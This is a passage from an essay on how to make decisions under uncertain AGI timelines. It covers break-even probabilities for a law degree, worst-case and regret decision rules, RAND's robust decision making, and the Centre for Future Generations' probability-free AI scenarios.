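Lifland also argued that nobody can avoid relying on some timeline. Someone deciding whether to go to law school might refuse to think about AGI because it is speculative, and so act as if it were far away. Another person might avoid all expensive commitments because the future is so uncertain, and so act as if AGI could be near. Lifland generally agrees with planning for extreme uncertainty, but finds the advice hard to follow without numbers. If someone thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next thousand years, they give it only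 a 0.5% chance of arriving in the next five. Someone who expresses extreme uncertainty by giving some weight to the heads of AI companies, many of whom expect AGI within five years, should make very different plans.

Alexander also argues that uncertainty doesn't justify assuming a late date. If nobody knows when AI will arrive, early dates deserve some probability as well as late ones. The biological anchors report shows the risk of neglecting early dates, since it gave little probability to some that many forecasters now think likely.

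Some of titotal's defenders answered that a bad formal model can be worse than none. One cited the economist Paul Samuelson, whose predictions that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one were influential because he had made them. Another example was *Growth in a Time of Debt*, a 2010 paper that politicians cited in favour of cutting public spending. Critics later found that a spreadsheet formula had left out five of 20 countries. Someone's vague feeling about public debt would have had less influence than the paper's precise figures.

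This is a good objection to presenting a weak model as strong evidence, but a weaker objection to building one, because other people can check a model's calculations. Critics found the spreadsheet error that way, and titotal did the same with the AI 2027 code. But such checks take time, and many people will act on the result before anyone finishes them.

If people act on a forecast and AI takes longer than it predicted, the harm depends on what they did. A writer who defended acting on AI 2027 listed decisions people had reported, including saving more, moving into AI safety work, and delaying a doctorate, a house purchase or children. The writer thought these were sensible precautions that people could recover from if AI took longer. That seems right about extra savings, but some people who put off having children will find they have waited too long.

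Lifland is right that every choice involves some assumption about the future, but the assumption may be a weak one. Someone can decide to go to law school without predicting the year AGI will arrive, as long as they think the chance of its arriving too early is low enough.

### The probability at which a decision flips

Suppose a three-year law degree costs $C$, counting fees and lost earnings, and brings extra earnings of $B$ over a full career. Let $p$ be the chance that AI makes the degree worthless before it has paid anything back. The expected gain from studying is

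$$(1-p)B - C$$

This is zero when

$$p^* = 1 - \frac{C}{B}$$

If the degree costs \$240,000 and brings in \$960,000, $p^*$ is 75%. The student should enrol only if $p$ is lower than that.

The expert panel's answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Counting all of that 20% as a total loss is too pessimistic, since someone who graduates in 2030 would have had years of higher pay by then, but 20% is still far below the threshold. A reader who shares the AI Futures Project's view might put the chance at 90%, which is above the threshold. Someone who can't decide between these estimates can take a weighted average. The decision changes only if the 90% estimate gets more than 79% of the weight, because 0.79 × 90% + 0.21 × 20% is about 75%, the threshold.

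**A forecast can therefore be very uncertain and still be good enough for a decision.** A student who believes only that $p$ is between 5% and 70% knows almost nothing about when AI will arrive. But the student should enrol whether $p$ is 5% or 70%, so a better timeline model wouldn't change the choice.

The same forecast can be useless for deciding whether to take a less profitable degree. If the extra earnings are only \$400,000, the threshold drops to 40%, which is within the forecast's range of 5% to 70%. In the weighted average, giving 29% of the weight to the view that AI will come soon is enough to change the decision. The quality of timeline models therefore matters to this student. It also matters to someone considering ten years of medical training, because a longer course costs more and gives AI more time to arrive before the first full salary.

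Being able to stop early also raises the threshold. Suppose the law student pays \$80,000 a year and will know by the end of the first year whether AI is about to make the degree worthless. If it is, the student can leave having lost \$80,000 instead of \$240,000, and if not, the student still gains \$720,000. The threshold becomes 720/(720 + 80) = 90%. No real signal is that reliable, so the true threshold is between 75% and 90%. Nearer questions are useful here because a student who has written down in advance which results would justify leaving is more likely to notice them in time.

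The calculation leaves out AI's effect on the student's other options. If AI replaced office workers as well as lawyers, the salary given up during the degree might be among the last the student could have earned. Studying would then cost more in the case where the degree doesn't pay off, which lowers the threshold.

### Sets of probabilities and the worst case

People who don't think they can justify any single value of $p$ can instead use a set of probabilities, such as every value from 20% to 90%. In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for making decisions with such a set. The decision-maker calculates each option's expected result under every probability in the set, then chooses the option whose worst expected result is best.

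| | $p$ = 20% | $p$ = 90% | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first law degree | Gain of \$528,000 | Loss of \$144,000 | Loss of \$144,000 |
| Don't take it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule excludes the degree, even though studying is the better choice for most values in the set. One argument for such caution is that people can be persuaded by a case that is wrong, so someone who has just read a persuasive case for acting on a particular forecast may be right to ask what happens if it is mistaken.

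The main objection to this rule is that its recommendation depends entirely on the most pessimistic value in the set. It would recommend the degree if the set ended at 74% but not if it ended at 76%. The student who couldn't justify a single probability now has to justify where the set ends, which is no easier. A timeline model can help by giving reasons to exclude some values, but the choice then depends again on inputs that were set by judgment.

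Other cautious rules can give the opposite answer. One is to minimize the largest possible regret, where regret is the difference between what an option brings and what the best option would have brought. For the student, the largest possible regret is \$144,000 from enrolling and \$528,000 from not enrolling, so this rule favours enrolling.

### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the research organisation RAND developed another approach, robust decision making, and set it out in a 2003 book. It starts from a plan instead of a forecast. Analysts run a computer model of the plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, without saying how likely each combination is. They look for conditions that the failures share, change the plan to deal with them, and test it again. Decision-makers consider probabilities only at the end, if at all,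 to judge whether the remaining failures are likely enough to worry about.

Lempert and colleagues have used this approach to help water agencies plan for climate change. Nobody had to agree on a rainfall forecast before looking for the combinations of drought, demand and lost supply that would make an agency's plan fail.

The law student can do a small version by hand. Suppose the full-time degree runs from autumn 2027 to mid-2030, costs \$240,000 and adds \$32,000 a year to the student's pay. A part-time degree takes a year longer and costs \$120,000, but adds only \$24,000 a year because it comes from a less prestigious school. Since nobody knows the extra pay exactly, the student also tries doubling both figures. Ignoring interest, the results are:

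| | Extra pay as stated | Extra pay doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time degree pays for itself if the extra pay lasts until | Start of 2038 | Spring 2034 |
| Part-time degree pays for itself if it lasts until | Mid-2036 | Start of 2034 |
| Full-time degree is the better of the two if it lasts beyond | Mid-2042 | Start of 2035 |

The student can now ask whether lawyers will still earn more in the mid-2030s, instead of when AGI will arrive. The table also shows that the size of the extra pay matters as much as AI does. Doubling it moves the full-time degree's break-even date almost four years earlier, and the student can learn about lawyers' pay much more easily than about AI.

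Zvi recommends a similar test for plans about AI itself. A plan is bad if it needs superintelligence to arrive after 2027, or if it assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer.

The main difficulty is that a robust plan may not exist. Someone who wants to influence AI policy might join the current government if AGI is three years away, but spend a decade building expertise if it is thirty years away. Doing half of each could achieve little in either case. When every plan fails in some scenario, people have to judge which failures are more likely, which again requires probabilities. The law student faces a milder version of this problem, since the part-time degree is safer if AI comes early and the full-time one pays more if it comes late. The results also depend on which assumptions the analysts vary, so they won't show a failure that nobody included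 in the model.

### Scenarios without probabilities

Scenario planners describe several possible futures without giving odds. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, did this for policymakers in *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* (2025). It listed 25 factors that could affect important decisions about AI, cut them to nine by removing those that were mainly causes or effects of others, and turned each into a yes-or-no question. One was whether AI agents could make the whole AI research process at least three times as fast. Others concerned safety methods, the US lead over China and an international agreement.

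Nine yes-or-no questions have $2^9 = 512$ combinations of answers. The team discarded those they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, then grouped the rest into about ten stories. For instance, they ruled out an escalating AI race between the United States and China without automated AI research, which removed 128 combinations. They then revised the stories in response to comments from twenty outside experts. The team had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but they added a second ending in which the rivalry continues.

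CFG considered giving each scenario a likelihood but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to think about every possibility and the decisions that might lead there, rather than concentrate on the most likely one. Leaving out likelihoods also avoids the false precision of a model that multiplies guesses. The scenarios still include numbers. For example, training compute initially grows 2.5-fold a year if AI reaches a plateau and 3.5-fold if it takes off. CFG chose these numbers to fit the stories and presents them as descriptions, not predictions.

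Readers may still supply their own probabilities when scenarios come without them. People tend to spread probability evenly over the options they see, so splitting the arms race into two endings could make an arms race seem likelier. The choice of scenarios also affects their judgment. CFG left out futures in which powerful AI models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It says it did so because misuse matters more for policy, not because the other outcome is unlikely. But a minister who reads only the published scenarios will see free release lead to disaster every time, and may restrict it more than the evidence justifies.

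The larger objection is that policymakers have to divide limited money among these futures, and they can't work out how much to spend on each from a list without odds. Finding the probability at which a decision flips can help here too. Suppose a safety measure costs \$1 billion and prevents \$100 billion of damage, but only if AI takes off. It is worth buying if the chance of a take-off is above 1%. A minister doesn't need a trusted timeline model to conclude that the chance is higher than that, but would need a much better forecast if the measure cost \$40 billion, because the threshold would then be 40%.
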